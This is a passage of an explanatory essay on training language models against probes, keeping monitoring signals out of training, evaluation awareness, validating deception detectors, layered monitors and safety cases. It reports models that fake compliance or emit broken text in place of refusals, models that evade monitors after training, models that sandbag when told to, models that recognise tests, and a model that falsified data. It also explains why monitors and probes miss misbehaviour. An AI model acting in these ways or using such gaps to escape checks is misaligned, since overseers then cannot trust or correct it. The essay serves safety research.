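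Updating the probe makes this shift useless. After each change to the model, software runs a fixed set of labelled answers through it and continues training the probe on the new activations. The probe's boundary moves back between the two groups, and the loss rises again. For harmfulness, the labelled set contained 750 harmful and 750 harmless answers, and a single linear probe was trained for 2,000 steps for every training step of the model.

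### Harmful answers under frozen and updated probes

The researchers needed models that comply with harmful requests, so they used Mistral 7B Instruct, which has little safety training, and a version of Llama 3 8B from which software had removed the refusal direction. They tested single linear probes and a set of 16 probes that read a nonlinear transformation of the activations. The set flags a token if any of its probes fires.

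With frozen probes, the probe loss fell to zero, but the average harmfulness score on 100 test requests stayed above 0.40 for both models and every type of probe. The score runs from 0 to 1 and rates how useful an answer would be to someone with harmful intentions. Harmful and harmless activations had moved across the fixed boundary together, much as in the example above. Probes that were updated during training rotated by up to about 90 degrees as the model changed, and the harmfulness score fell.

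The table gives the harmfulness scores on 40 further requests, which the researchers had not used to choose the best version of each model.

| Training | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B without refusals |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| DPO with 750 pairs | 0.15 | 0.52 |
| Frozen linear probe | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| Updated linear probe | 0.06 | 0.22 |
| Linear probe refitted from scratch at each step | 0.09 | 0.10 |
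| Frozen set of 16 probes | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Updated set of 16 probes | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Set of 16 probes refitted from scratch at each step | 0.05 | 0.22 |

The original Llama, with its refusals intact, scored 0.09. The difference between frozen and updated probes is large in both models. Smaller differences are less reliable. Elsewhere, the paper reports a score of 0.35 on the same requests for what appears to be the same Llama model trained with an updated linear probe, so a gap of 0.1 between two methods means little. The number of probes in the set made little difference on Mistral, and neither did replacing the loss with one that keeps pushing tokens after they have passed the margin.

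DPO matched the updated probes on Mistral once both methods had 5,000 pairs, so the probes' advantage in that comparison is that they need fewer labelled examples.

The models trained with updated probes also withstood two common kinds of jailbreak. Llama trained with 16 updated probes scored 0.07 under both, while the original Llama scored 0.10 under one and 0.59 under the other. A second attempt to remove refusals raised the original Llama's score from 0.09 to 0.76 but changed the scores of models trained with updated probes by at most 0.07. However, neither jailbreak was designed for models trained this way, and the researchers caution that the results do not show that the models are secure.

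### What the models wrote instead of refusing

The models rarely learned to refuse. In the versions the researchers selected, explicit refusals made up at most 1% of answers to harmful requests. Some answers changed the subject in a helpful tone. Llama answered a request for a bomb-making tutorial by explaining that a "bomb" is an exceptionally tasty dish and giving a recipe for chicken fajitas. Others only appeared to comply, for example with a program that looked like malware but did nothing useful. A large share, especially from Mistral, were broken text, including one answer about fake customer reviews that was a list of numbers from 1 to 61.

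A harmfulness score counts all of these as successes, since none of them helps a malicious user, but they would be poor answers in a product. A user who asks about a dangerous subject for a legitimate reason learns nothing from a broken reply, and fake compliance is misleading. This happened because the loss penalised activations that looked harmful and its KL term covered only ordinary requests, so neither part favoured a clear refusal over nonsense. A developer could add demonstrations of good refusals, and the researchers suggest that their method could complement training on outputs.

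The improvement also didn't survive further training. After training on 400 harmless conversations, the version of Llama made safe with 16 updated probes went from a harmfulness score of 0.09 to 0.83, while the original Llama went only from 0.11 to 0.12. The researchers suspect, but haven't tested, that the safety training was a small adjustment to a harmful model and that the new training overwrote it. A developer using this method would have to apply it late in training and test the model again after any later change, even training on harmless data.

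### Honesty under pressure

The third model, Qwen3-14B, writes out its reasoning before answering. The researchers trained it with probes for dishonesty at 16 layers and tested it on MASK, a benchmark that asks a model what it believes and then pressures it to say something else. For example, Qwen agrees that *Tyrannosaurus rex* was a real animal. When asked to write a forceful article proving that the dinosaur never existed, the original model invented whistleblowers and a declassified memo. The trained model objected that the claim was false.

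The share of honest answers rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with a single updated linear probe, to 0.70 with a set of nonlinear probes, and to 0.75 with a set of linear probes. The answers stayed coherent, and the model's general ability was about the same as before.

These figures are probably somewhat too high because the researchers used the same 100 MASK questions to choose a version of the model and to report its honesty. In each run, they saved up to 30 versions and picked the most honest one that kept at least 95% of the model's general ability. With 100 questions, chance alone moves a score by about 5 percentage points, so this selection could explain part of the rise to 0.63 but hardly the rise to 0.75.

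It is also unclear whether Qwen became more honest in general or just less willing to follow an instruction to say something false, because the two would look the same on MASK. The second is possible because the probes were built from examples in which instructions told a model to deceive, and several lie detectors that von Klinski and colleagues tested responded partly to whether an answer follows instructions. Qwen's scores on a separate test of following instructions held up, but those instructions did not ask for falsehoods.

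### Fitting a new probe after training

After training against a probe, a developer needs to know whether probes can still detect the property. The researchers fitted new linear probes to the finished models, again using labelled answers, and tested these probes on 250 fresh examples of each kind.

| Training | Mistral 7B, harmfulness | Llama 3 8B, harmfulness | Qwen3-14B, dishonesty |
|---|---|---|---|
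| None | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| Updated linear probe | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Updated set of 16 probes | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.99 |

These AUROCs are all close to the original models'. Training against frozen probes had also left the property detectable, with AUROCs from 0.85 to 0.90. A developer who relied only on the frozen probe would have thought that harmfulness was gone, even though a new probe would have detected it. When the researchers repeated the test on other collections of text, including some unconnected with training, the AUROC fell by at most 0.06.

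However, this test is easier than catching a model that misbehaves. The labelled answers came from existing datasets or from the models before training, so each AUROC shows only that the new model's activations still distinguish harmful text from harmless text when it reads them. A model needs some such distinction to understand what it reads, however it then behaves. For dishonesty, the probes had AUROCs of 0.98 to 0.99 on the kind of examples used to fit them, but only 0.69 to 0.72 on MASK, which the researchers used to measure honesty. The original model's AUROC on MASK was only 0.73, so training reduced detection little, but detection was already weak.

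Llama answered a request about a bomb with a dessert recipe, and a new probe gave its highest scores to the word "bomb". The researchers see this as a sign that the concept remains detectable. It also shows that the score can be only loosely tied to behaviour, since the probe was responding to a word in a harmless answer.

### The 2025 study of toxicity

Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, had already tried passing gradients through a frozen probe. They trained Gemma-3-1B, a small model without safety training, on 10,000 toxic comments from online discussions. They wanted it to learn from the comments without becoming toxic. They added $\lambda\,p_{\text{probe}}(h)$ to the usual loss for predicting text. This term is a constant multiplied by the probe's estimate that the activations were toxic.

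Ordinary training on the comments raised the share of toxic answers from 22% to 38%. Adding the probe lowered it only to 35%, a difference of three answers in a test of 100. In a comparison of ways to combine ten probes, raising $\lambda$ from 1 to 1,000 did not reliably help either. One possible explanation, based on the September result, is that a model can easily satisfy a frozen probe with a shift. Another is that predicting toxic comments well still lowered the loss, so the data counteracted the penalty, as in Goodfire's pirate example.

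The probe's AUROC was 0.942 after this training, compared with 0.974 after ordinary training, and a newly fitted probe reached 0.973. Wehner and Fritz think that the scores of toxic and harmless examples all became smaller but stayed in much the same order. If so, lowering the threshold would restore most of the accuracy. Their explanation matches what happened to the frozen probes in the September study.

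Wehner and Fritz also used probes to label preference pairs for DPO. Toxic answers fell from 23% to 14%, compared with 11% when a text classifier labeled the pairs. New probes had an AUROC of 0.926 on the model trained with the probe's labels and 0.770 on the one trained with the classifier's. If that difference is real, keeping activations out of training doesn't guarantee that they stay easy to read. But Wehner and Fritz ran each experiment once and describe their results as noisy. They also could not tell whether the model had stopped processing toxic ideas or had only stopped expressing them in its output.

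### The case for keeping internal signals out of training

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gave an early version of the objection in MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons why he expects advanced AI to be lethal. He argues that training against a thought that an interpretability tool has detected also trains against the tool's ability to detect it. The tool may stop detecting the thought because the thought is gone or because it now takes another form. Gradient descent lowers the loss in both cases, and the developer sees the same result.

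Wehner and Fritz note that Zvi Mowshowitz (2025), a writer on AI, calls training against interpretability tools "the most forbidden technique". *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* describes his position as being that developers should never use these signals for training. Researchers have deliberately trained models to evade probes, and some of those models succeeded.

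The objection depends on the value of keeping a signal out of training. Machine learning researchers keep test questions out of the training data because a model's score on questions it has practised is a poor measure of its ability. Similarly, a developer who has trained only on outputs can check the model's reasoning and activations for problems that do not show up in the outputs. A commenter on *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, Nanda's February 2026 essay, argues that each of these checks is on an earlier stage of the process that produces the output. After training on the activations, the developer has no earlier stage to check. If bad behaviour is no longer visible, that may be only because the activations have become unreadable.

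The same commenter worries that AI companies tend to assume a useful technique doesn't hide misbehaviour until somebody shows that it does. The companies would therefore probably adopt a method that appeared to stop cheating in training, even if nobody had an independent detector to confirm the result.

### Discarding suspicious runs or training on the alarm

A detector can also be useful without being used in training. *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* compares two people looking for a French speaker. One asks passers-by to translate a phrase, and the first who can do it really does speak French. The other puts up a poster offering a million pounds to anyone who can say the phrase in French, and the first passer-by asks ChatGPT for a translation and collects the money. Both use the same test, but the poster led people to prepare for it.

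An invented example illustrates the difference. Suppose a developer trains 1,000 models in separate runs, and 100 of them are deceptive. A detector flags 90% of the deceptive models (90) and 5% of the honest ones (45). If the developer discards every flagged model, 865 remain, of which 10 (about 1.2%) are deceptive.

Bayes' rule gives the same answer. Passing the test multiplies the odds that a model is honest by the ratio of the two chances of passing:

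$$\frac{P(\text{honest}\mid\text{pass})}{P(\text{deceptive}\mid\text{pass})} = \frac{0.90}{0.10}\times\frac{0.95}{0.10} = 85.5.$$

Suppose instead that the developer trains every model until the detector no longer flags it. Of the 90 flagged deceptive models, 45 become honest and 45 become evasive. With the 10 that the detector originally missed, 55 of the 1,000 models are deceptive, or 5.5%. Training has nearly halved the number of deceptive models without discarding any. But every model now passes, so the second fraction in the formula is 1, and passing gives no information about whether a model is deceptive. To match the 1.2% achieved by discarding flagged models, training could make no more than about 1.7% of the flagged deceptive models evasive.

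A second detector that played no part in training would help. If it caught 80% of the 55 remaining deceptive models and flagged 5% of the honest ones, discarding the models it flagged would bring the share of deceptive models back to 1.2%. If training against the first detector had also weakened the second, so that it caught only 40%, the share would be 3.5%. A second detector is therefore useful only to the extent that it fails on different models from the first.

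Discarding works well in this example because honest models are common and the detector is good. *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* acknowledges that both assumptions may fail. If only 1% of models were aligned, and aligned models were only twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, about 2% of the models that passed would be aligned. Discarding the models that failed would then not be enough, and the developer would need a better way to produce aligned ones.

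In practice, there is no sharp line between training against a detector and checking the model afterwards. A developer who discards a model because of the detector's result will usually change the training before trying again, so after many attempts the detector has influenced training through the developer's choices. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, considers this a legitimate use of detectors. In *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral*, it says that researchers could develop remedies for misalignment by iterating against a detector, or even training against it, and that a more robust detector would make this more useful.

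### Replies to the objection

Nanda is unsure whether companies should ever train their most advanced models in this way, but thinks it would be a mistake not to find out. Some aims may be easier to specify through activations than through behaviour, such as getting a model to act for the right reasons rather than behave well only because it has recognised that someone is watching. He also points out that all training uses imperfect substitutes for what developers want, including the human ratings of answers that they routinely train on. He sees no reason in principle to treat activations differently, and wants experiments to determine how much harm training on them does.

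*When is it better to train on the alignment proxy* similarly argues that an ordinary training loss already contains many signals that correlate with good behaviour, so developers can't avoid training on some of them. They have to choose which to train on and which to hold back, and this choice affects how well they can measure alignment later and how much it would cost to retrain the model.

Nanda also questions how much there is to protect, because he does not trust any existing lie detector and, in early 2026, considered interpretability's role in companies' safety reports experimental. He also does not expect all tools to fail together. If training breaks linear probes, nonlinear probes or activation oracles might still work, as might a probe for another concept. This weakens the analogy with a single set of test questions only if a developer can establish which tools fail together, and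 nobody has yet shown this for the tools he lists.

Goodfire, which has a commercial interest in the answer, proposes deliberately using different tools for training and testing. Developers would train with tools that need little computation, such as sparse autoencoders, and test with tools that need much more, such as activation oracles and AI agents that investigate a model at length. Testing can use far more computation because it happens once before release, while training needs a signal at every step. Goodfire admits that most tools rely on similar assumptions about how models represent concepts, which limits how independent they can be. It calls all the proposed solutions hypothetical and says they need extensive testing before anyone uses them on the most advanced models.

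Wehner and Fritz trained ten toxicity probes on different samples of data, and the probes' directions had an average cosine similarity of only 0.25. Yet after training against a single frozen probe, two probes not used in training did about as well as the one that was, with AUROCs of 0.947 and 0.942. Probes with different weights can still depend on the same information in the same layer, so a change in that layer can affect all of them.

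Steven Byrnes accepts the objection for language models but thinks that another design could avoid it. He uses the example of compassion. People feel bad when they believe that a distant friend is suffering, so the brain seems to contain something that detects beliefs and turns them into a reward. This doesn't usually teach people to stop noticing suffering. Byrnes's explanation is that the reward changes what they want, while a separate learning process shapes their beliefs. Language models lack this separation. He acknowledges that if a system built his way happens on a form of deception that the detector misses, the reward will still reinforce it. The fixed copy that Prasad and colleagues used leaves a similar gap.

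### Nanda's prediction about refitting

In February 2026, before the results from Zurich and Tübingen, Nanda predicted that developers who train against a frozen probe can probably fit another one afterwards. He thought refitting the probe every 100 steps or so would probably make training more effective, but would produce models whose activations are hard to probe at all. In a later reply, he explained that repeated refitting puts much more pressure on "the property of being probeable".

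The September study supports the first two parts. Training against frozen probes left harmfulness easy to detect with a new probe, and training against updated probes changed behaviour far more. New probes did about as well on models trained with updated probes as on models trained with frozen ones, so the study did not find the damage that Nanda feared. A commenter had suggested a possible explanation. If a model first responds by shifting its activations in a way that a new linear probe can follow, it may keep doing so after each refit instead of changing to a form that no linear probe can read. The large rotation of the updated probes is consistent with that explanation.

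However, Nanda claimed that refitting would *eventually* break probing, and the training in this study was very short. The harmfulness runs had 50 steps with 16 answers each, or 800 answers in total, and the honesty runs had 30 steps. Training on that scale tests whether refitting damages detection quickly. It gives little information about a run of thousands of steps on a more capable model, which would have more time to find a representation that no simple probe can detect.

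When the researchers refitted the probe from scratch after every step, some of the later layers became harder to probe, which is the direction Nanda expected. Their main comparison uses AUROCs from whichever layer works best, so it would not show a loss in other layers. The labelled texts also limit the evidence, because a model could keep recognising other people's lies while making its own hard to detect.

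The study therefore shows that training against a probe does not always destroy the ability to monitor a model, but it does not establish that a developer could safely use an updated probe on a frontier model and rely on another probe for the final check. A better test would train against one tool for much longer and then measure how often several others catch the remaining misbehaviour in the trained model's own answers.

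Nanda doubts that companies will adopt these methods soon, because their training software is complex and mistakes are expensive. Some commenters disagree, and one estimates that the necessary changes would take a few days. Nanda accepts that adding a probe's score to a reward would be easier than passing gradients through the probe. The technical obstacle may therefore not last long if the method makes models more useful.

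### Keeping written reasoning away from graders

OpenAI already applies the held-out principle to written reasoning. Its announcement, which the website CommunityOne reposted as *Accidental CoT Grading Analysis*, says that it avoids penalising misaligned reasoning during reinforcement learning so that monitors can still rely on the written reasoning. The automated graders that help set the reward should therefore not see this reasoning. A model that lost reward for writing down a plan to cheat could learn to omit the plan and still cheat. Wehner and Fritz cite an experiment by Baker and colleagues in which training against a monitor of written reasoning led to this kind of evasion.

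The rule can be hard to follow in a large training system. In 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had accidentally included models' reasoning in the input to some graders while training models that it later released. It corrected the reward calculations and found no clear evidence that the reasoning had become less useful for monitoring. In *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, Redwood Research mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis.

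Hiding the reasoning from graders removes only the most direct pressure on it. The same weights produce the reasoning and the answer, so a reward for the answer can still change how the model reasons. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* found that reinforcement learning at the scale then in use did not appear to make reasoning meaningfully harder to monitor. But GPT-6 Astra's reasoning did become harder to monitor, even though, as far as OpenAI can tell, it was under no significant direct pressure. A company that keeps a signal out of training therefore still has to check that the signal works in each new model.

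## How far monitoring can support a claim that a model is safe

Suppose a developer runs a deception detector on every test of a new model and never gets an alarm. This shows that the model has no dangerous tendency to deceive only if four things are true: the tests resemble deployment closely enough to bring out any such tendency, the tendency would show up in the recorded text or activations, the detector would pick it up there, and training has not altered the signal since anyone last checked the detector.

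Let $q$ be the chance that an alarm would have sounded if the model did have the tendency. It is the product of four probabilities, each of which assumes that the earlier premises hold:

$$q = q_{\text{represented}}\times q_{\text{read}}\times q_{\text{tests}}\times q_{\text{training}}.$$

If $\pi$ is the probability that the developer gave to the tendency before testing, and the detector never raises false alarms, then

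$$P(\text{tendency}\mid\text{no alarm}) = \frac{\pi(1-q)}{\pi(1-q) + (1-\pi)}.$$

With $\pi$ at 10% and each of the four premises 90% likely to hold, $q$ is 66%, and silence from the detector lowers the probability of a dangerous tendency from 10% to 3.7%. If the tests have only a 50% chance of bringing out the tendency, $q$ falls to 36%, and silence lowers the probability only to 6.6%. Silence is therefore evidence of safety, but one weak premise can remove most of its value. Nobody can measure the premises' probabilities for a real model, so the example only illustrates the reasoning.

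### What a detector can miss

Some tendencies produce no internal signal that a monitor could detect during a test. A model that would sabotage code only for one company may not compute anything about sabotage while it answers a history question. A model could also have learned to give false answers without any internal step that marks them as false. Even a perfect activation monitor would flag nothing in either case.

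Even when the activations carry the information, a probe may miss it by measuring the wrong direction. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) cites a study that found more than 800 perpendicular steering directions for writing code. It also cites work by Bailey and colleagues in which models gave the same harmful outputs with activations that safety probes did not flag. Monitoring one direction with a probe therefore can't rule out that the model uses another.

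Tests can differ from deployment in length as well as in subject. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) explains that a persistent model has more opportunities to take unwanted actions. Suppose each step has a 1 in 10,000 chance of such an action. About 0.2% of 20-step tests would then include one, compared with about 18% of 2,000-step tasks. OpenAI now recommends that tests match the length of real tasks as well as their mix.

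Training against a detector can alter the signal, as the previous section described, but so can replacing the model with a new one. *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports on an analysis by researchers at the University of Oxford and SaferAI, who point out that a new model behaves differently as soon as it goes live, while the monitor applies rules written for the old one until somebody updates them. Companies also tend to drop monitoring rules that have never caught a real problem. This saves effort, but a rule for detecting a rare catastrophe would seem useless until it was needed.

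### Models that recognise a test

A test that closely copies deployment can still fail if the model detects that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. In September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI reported that evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% during an experimental OpenAI training run. The same study found causal evidence that evaluation awareness reduces covert behaviour, which is why OpenAI was cautious about the fall in o3's covert actions described earlier.

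A model can notice that it is being tested without mentioning it, so counting mentions misses some cases. Asking the model directly is no better, because the question itself suggests a test. Nguyen and colleagues instead looked for this recognition in the activations of Llama-3.3-70B. They made six probes to distinguish testing contexts from deployment, each a difference-of-means direction computed from a different dataset. On a benchmark of test and deployment prompts, the probes had AUROCs from 0.642 to 0.829.

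The researchers chose a probe with an AUROC of 0.816 for further experiments. Random directions scored 0.517, and classifiers that used only prompt length or only the number of special characters scored 0.584 and 0.598, respectively. These controls make it unlikely that the probe was just measuring length or special characters. The scores are probably a little high because the researchers used the same benchmark to pick the best of 80 layers for each probe.

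They then applied the probe to four datasets used to study deception. It classified 37% of the prompts as test-like in one dataset, which had short prompts describing realistic situations, and 81%, 94% and 100% in the others. If Llama makes the same distinction, it classifies most of these tests as artificial. But the probe also tended to give more test-like scores to structured prompts and to conversations in which the assistant had acted deceptively, so part of the result may come from the style or subject of the datasets.

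A separate experiment tested whether the signal could undo the effect of awareness. The researchers told Llama to do badly on a test of hazardous knowledge, which lowered its accuracy from 58.6% to 15.6%. Steering with the probes recovered less than 5% of the lost accuracy, and steering with sparse autoencoder features recovered at most 25%. One of the more effective features was for Japanese emoticons, which suggests that some of the recovery had nothing to do with recognising tests. Adding a sentence about deployment to the prompt recovered 83%. The probe could partly distinguish tests from deployment, but the researchers could barely use it to see how the model would have behaved without the instruction to fail.

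Newer measurements are designed to connect a model's awareness of being tested to what it does. Anthropic gives an AI investigator interpretability tools and has it review transcripts from an automated audit of behaviour. A judge then scores each transcript from 1 to 10, and a score of 6 or more means that the internal readings link awareness of a test to a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 32% of Claude Opus 5's transcripts scored 6 or more, compared with 35% for Claude Mythos 5.1, 36% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 43% for Claude Mythos 5.2.

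cheema argues that Anthropic's wording leaves even the frequency of awareness unclear, and that the company has given almost no estimate of its size or direction of effect on Mythos 5.2. The direction is not obvious. A model might behave better because it expects to be judged, or worse because it believes that nobody real can get hurt. What a developer needs is evaluation invariance, meaning that the model behaves the same way whether or not it believes that it is in a test. An invariant model could recognise every test without making the results misleading. Measuring invariance requires changing the model's belief while leaving everything else alone, and the Sonnet 4.5 experiment described at the start shows how hard it is to know that an intervention has done only that.

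### Why deception detectors are hard to validate

A developer needs a collection of confirmed lies to measure how many lies a detector misses. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, of Google DeepMind, argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) that researchers currently lack the necessary examples. A false statement alone doesn't establish deception, because the model might be mistaken, playing a role or following an instruction. To distinguish these cases from deception, researchers have to infer what the model believed and was trying to achieve.

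A model's beliefs are hard to infer because the usual evidence is more of its own output. Von Klinski and colleagues compared a model's answer with what it says as an ordinary assistant, which is reasonable for simple facts such as the shape of the earth. This doesn't help if the model gives the same false answer every time, or if its opinion changes with the context. Smith and colleagues consider several workarounds of this kind and conclude that they are valuable but insufficient on their own.

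Natural examples are also rare. GPT-6 Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of the simulated research task described earlier. By the $3/n$ rule, a detector would have to catch about 300 confirmed cases without a miss to show with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than 1% of them. Collecting that many would take about 176,000 runs at Astra's rate. All 300 would come from one scenario, so they would show little about how the detector handles deception elsewhere.

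Researchers therefore often create the examples they need. A model organism is a model deliberately trained to have a flaw, so that researchers know the right answer when they test a detector. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) examined whether such models give a fair test. They trained small OLMo and Gemma models, with about a billion weights each, to have one of three harmless quirks: treating false claims about baking cakes as true, favoring Italian food, or bringing up submarines whenever a conversation turned to the military.

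They trained each quirk in seven ways. In six, they took a finished model and trained it further on example conversations, invented documents or preference pairs, with or without unrelated data mixed in. In the seventh, they inserted the quirk into the preference data that the model's original developers had used for DPO. The seventh way is closer to how accidental faults arise, such as the compliance and flattery that models learned from public preference data.

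A stronger quirk would be easier to find, so the researchers adjusted the training until the versions showed their quirk about equally often. In new tests, nearly all showed it at a rate within six percentage points of the version trained on the altered DPO data. They also checked that an AI investigator could rarely guess the quirk from ordinary outputs, and left out the models for which it could. They then applied four interpretability tools, including activation oracles and steering.

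How well the tools worked depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the model, even though the behaviour was about equally strong across training methods. The version with the altered DPO data was often among the hardest to interpret. No other training method was consistently easy or hard across quirks, tools and model families. The researchers then trained 96 more models to imitate the outputs of the first set or of models instructed to show the quirk. The quirks were generally much harder to find in these 96 models.

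A detector that finds every planted flaw may be succeeding partly because of how researchers planted them. The models in this study were small and their quirks had nothing to do with deception, so the size of the effect in a frontier model is unknown. The result is still worrying because the training that most resembled ordinary development often produced the models that were hardest to interpret. A developer who wants to validate a detector should at least test it on flaws created in several ways and give the worst result more weight than the average.

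### What a second monitor adds

Developers can respond to an imperfect monitor by adding another. If both examine every case and either can raise an alarm, a bad action escapes only when both miss it:

$$P(\text{both miss}) = P(\text{first misses})\times P(\text{second misses}\mid\text{first missed}).$$

Suppose two monitors each miss 10% of bad actions. If their errors are independent, the second also misses 10% of what the first missed, so only 1% of bad actions go undetected. If they miss exactly the same actions, 10% go undetected and the second monitor adds nothing.

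Even partial overlap in what monitors miss can remove most of the benefit of combining them. Suppose that 5% of bad actions look innocent to every monitor, and that each monitor independently misses about 5.3% of the rest. One monitor then misses about 10% of all bad actions, two together miss about 5.3%, and three miss just over 5%. Adding more monitors of the same kind would never bring the figure below 5%.

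Kramár and colleagues' selected probe missed 42.5% of the attacks on Gemini that another model had reworded, and the judge model missed 20.7%. Together they would realistically miss between 8.8%, if their errors were independent, and 20.7%, if the judge missed only attacks that the probe also missed. Combining the detectors did lower the overall error, but that average doesn't show how many reworded attacks both would miss. To measure this, a developer would have to run one detector on the attacks that the other missed.

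Monitors can make the same errors because they were trained on the same labelled examples, or because they are language models from the same family. They can also rely on the same misleading evidence. The researchers from Oxford and SaferAI describe human reviewers who receive an AI agent's code along with the agent's explanation of it, and who tend to accept the stated intention. Over months, agents also write more of the tests and documentation that later reviewers use to decide what is normal. If the agents consistently miss a kind of problem, the tests can miss it too.

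How the monitors are arranged also matters. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), OpenAI uses classifiers that read activations at every token the model writes. The classifiers pass possible problems to automated investigators, which examine the model's actions, any available reasoning and the full sequence of events. This monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models.

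When investigators see only what classifiers pass on, a bad action is caught only if both recognise it. If each independently recognises 90% of the bad actions it sees, together they catch 81%. The investigators can reduce false alarms, which matters a great deal when bad actions are rare, but they can't recover anything the classifiers missed. A developer who reports "two layers of monitoring" should therefore explain whether the layers work side by side or one after the other.

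### What a safety case has to argue

A safety case uses such evidence to support a claim about a whole system. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define it as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) divides a safety case into objectives that the system must meet, arguments that it meets them, evidence for the arguments, and the scope within which they hold. For example, a developer might argue that a coding model won't sabotage the company's software, offer monitoring results as evidence, and limit the claim to internal use without internet access.

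The easiest argument that a model is safe is that it lacks the ability to cause a catastrophe. *Safety cases for frontier AI* suggests that developers of more dangerous models could argue instead that safeguards are effective, or that the model won't use its abilities to cause harm. The absence of alerts from a monitor is most relevant to this last argument, which is also the hardest to support because it has to cover situations that nobody has tested.

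Apollo Research applied the idea to scheming after testing o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI. It expected developers to rely partly on output monitors that had proved robust even against a model trying to evade them. Developers would also have to show that the model couldn't scheme in ways people couldn't read. Apollo described many of the necessary assumptions as open problems. The second requirement has since become harder to meet, because Astra can do much more than earlier models without writing out its reasoning.

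OpenAI proposed its own version on 28 September 2026 in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which calls for structured safety documentation before a company continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists the main measures. Developers would clean up training tasks that reward cheating, isolate the models, store records where nobody can alter them, and monitor runs live. They would also keep written reasoning away from automated graders and track whether models recognise tests, with thresholds above which training could not proceed.

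A threshold for measured awareness needs a signal held out from training to confirm the result, because repeatedly adjusting the training could select models whose awareness the measurement can't detect.

The proposal also tries to stop the team that wants to train a model from judging its own safety case. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, Bu's article for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, describes a dissenting report in which a second person looks for flaws in the safety case and separately estimates the risk. The training team has to respond. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and each can veto the run. Training stops automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time, and the company needs a plan for pausing the affected runs if a new discovery undermines the safety case.

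These rules address organisational failures more directly than measurement failures. A dissenter can notice that a test was unrealistic, but can't find out what a model believes if no tool can reveal it. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power will be hard, because each new level of capability adds complexity. The guidelines also cover only reinforcement learning, so a sound safety case for a training run would not show that the finished model was safe to release.

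Outside assessors can check some of the premises behind a safety claim. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz describes agreements that OpenAI signed with four assessors in November 2026. A team of six from Apollo Research will spend four months testing four claims: that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers, that strong tests don't bring out subversion, that models haven't attempted it in internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. The last claim is especially important because if that reasoning could go undetected, the absence of observed attempts would be much weaker evidence. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but can't ask it to remove findings merely because they are unfavourable. Mowshowitz welcomes the project but thinks it falls short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman,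 OpenAI's chief executive, had promised.

### The evidence behind Claude Opus 5.5's rating

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026. The model's *System Card* (2026) rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low". That risk depends on the model's abilities and the safeguards around it as well as on its tendencies. A model with some bad tendencies could still deserve a low rating if it were too weak or too closely contained to act on them.

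The rating rests on a Risk Report from August, the month before the release. Anthropic's earlier *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 shows how the company has structured this kind of argument. It begins with prior expectations, based on evidence such as experience with earlier models and the incentives in training. It then presents an alignment assessment and argues that the model could not have undermined it. The report also addresses evaluation awareness and the risk that training has made the tests less informative. These topics largely overlap with the four premises. One reason given for thinking the model could not undermine its assessment was its limited reliability on complex tasks, but this reason weakens as models become more capable.

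For Opus 5.5 itself, the main new evidence comes from an automated audit of its behaviour in thousands of simulated scenarios. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that the model had the best scores of any model so far and was much less likely than other recent models to exceed its limits or take actions that are hard to reverse. Anthropic had added longer tasks, impossible tasks and scenarios based on real incidents, which make the audit more like deployment, though the company says that the audit "still has limits".

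In the same audit, Anthropic's internal measurements linked awareness of a test to a choice in 36% of Opus 5.5's transcripts. Suppose the audit had found misbehaviour in 1% of all transcripts and in none of that 36%. The rate in the remaining 64% would then be about 1.6%. If the two groups of scenarios were otherwise alike, awareness would have hidden about a third of the misbehaviour, which would not change the overall assessment much. But the most tempting scenarios may also be the easiest for the model to recognise as tests. The audit would then provide the least evidence about the scenarios that matter most, and no simple correction would fix this.

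The good audit results also did not extend to every area. When Anthropic tested Opus 5.5 on security tasks without its usual product safeguards, the model refused malicious requests less often than any other model tested. It was the most willing to help with legitimate security work too, so the two results may have the same cause.

The outside evidence comes from METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates frontier models. METR had access to Opus 5.5 for ten business days and studied whether the model would greatly accelerate AI research at Anthropic. METR states that its summary does not try to assess the model's alignment, so its findings may support the claim that the model's abilities are limited, but they don't confirm that its intentions are good.

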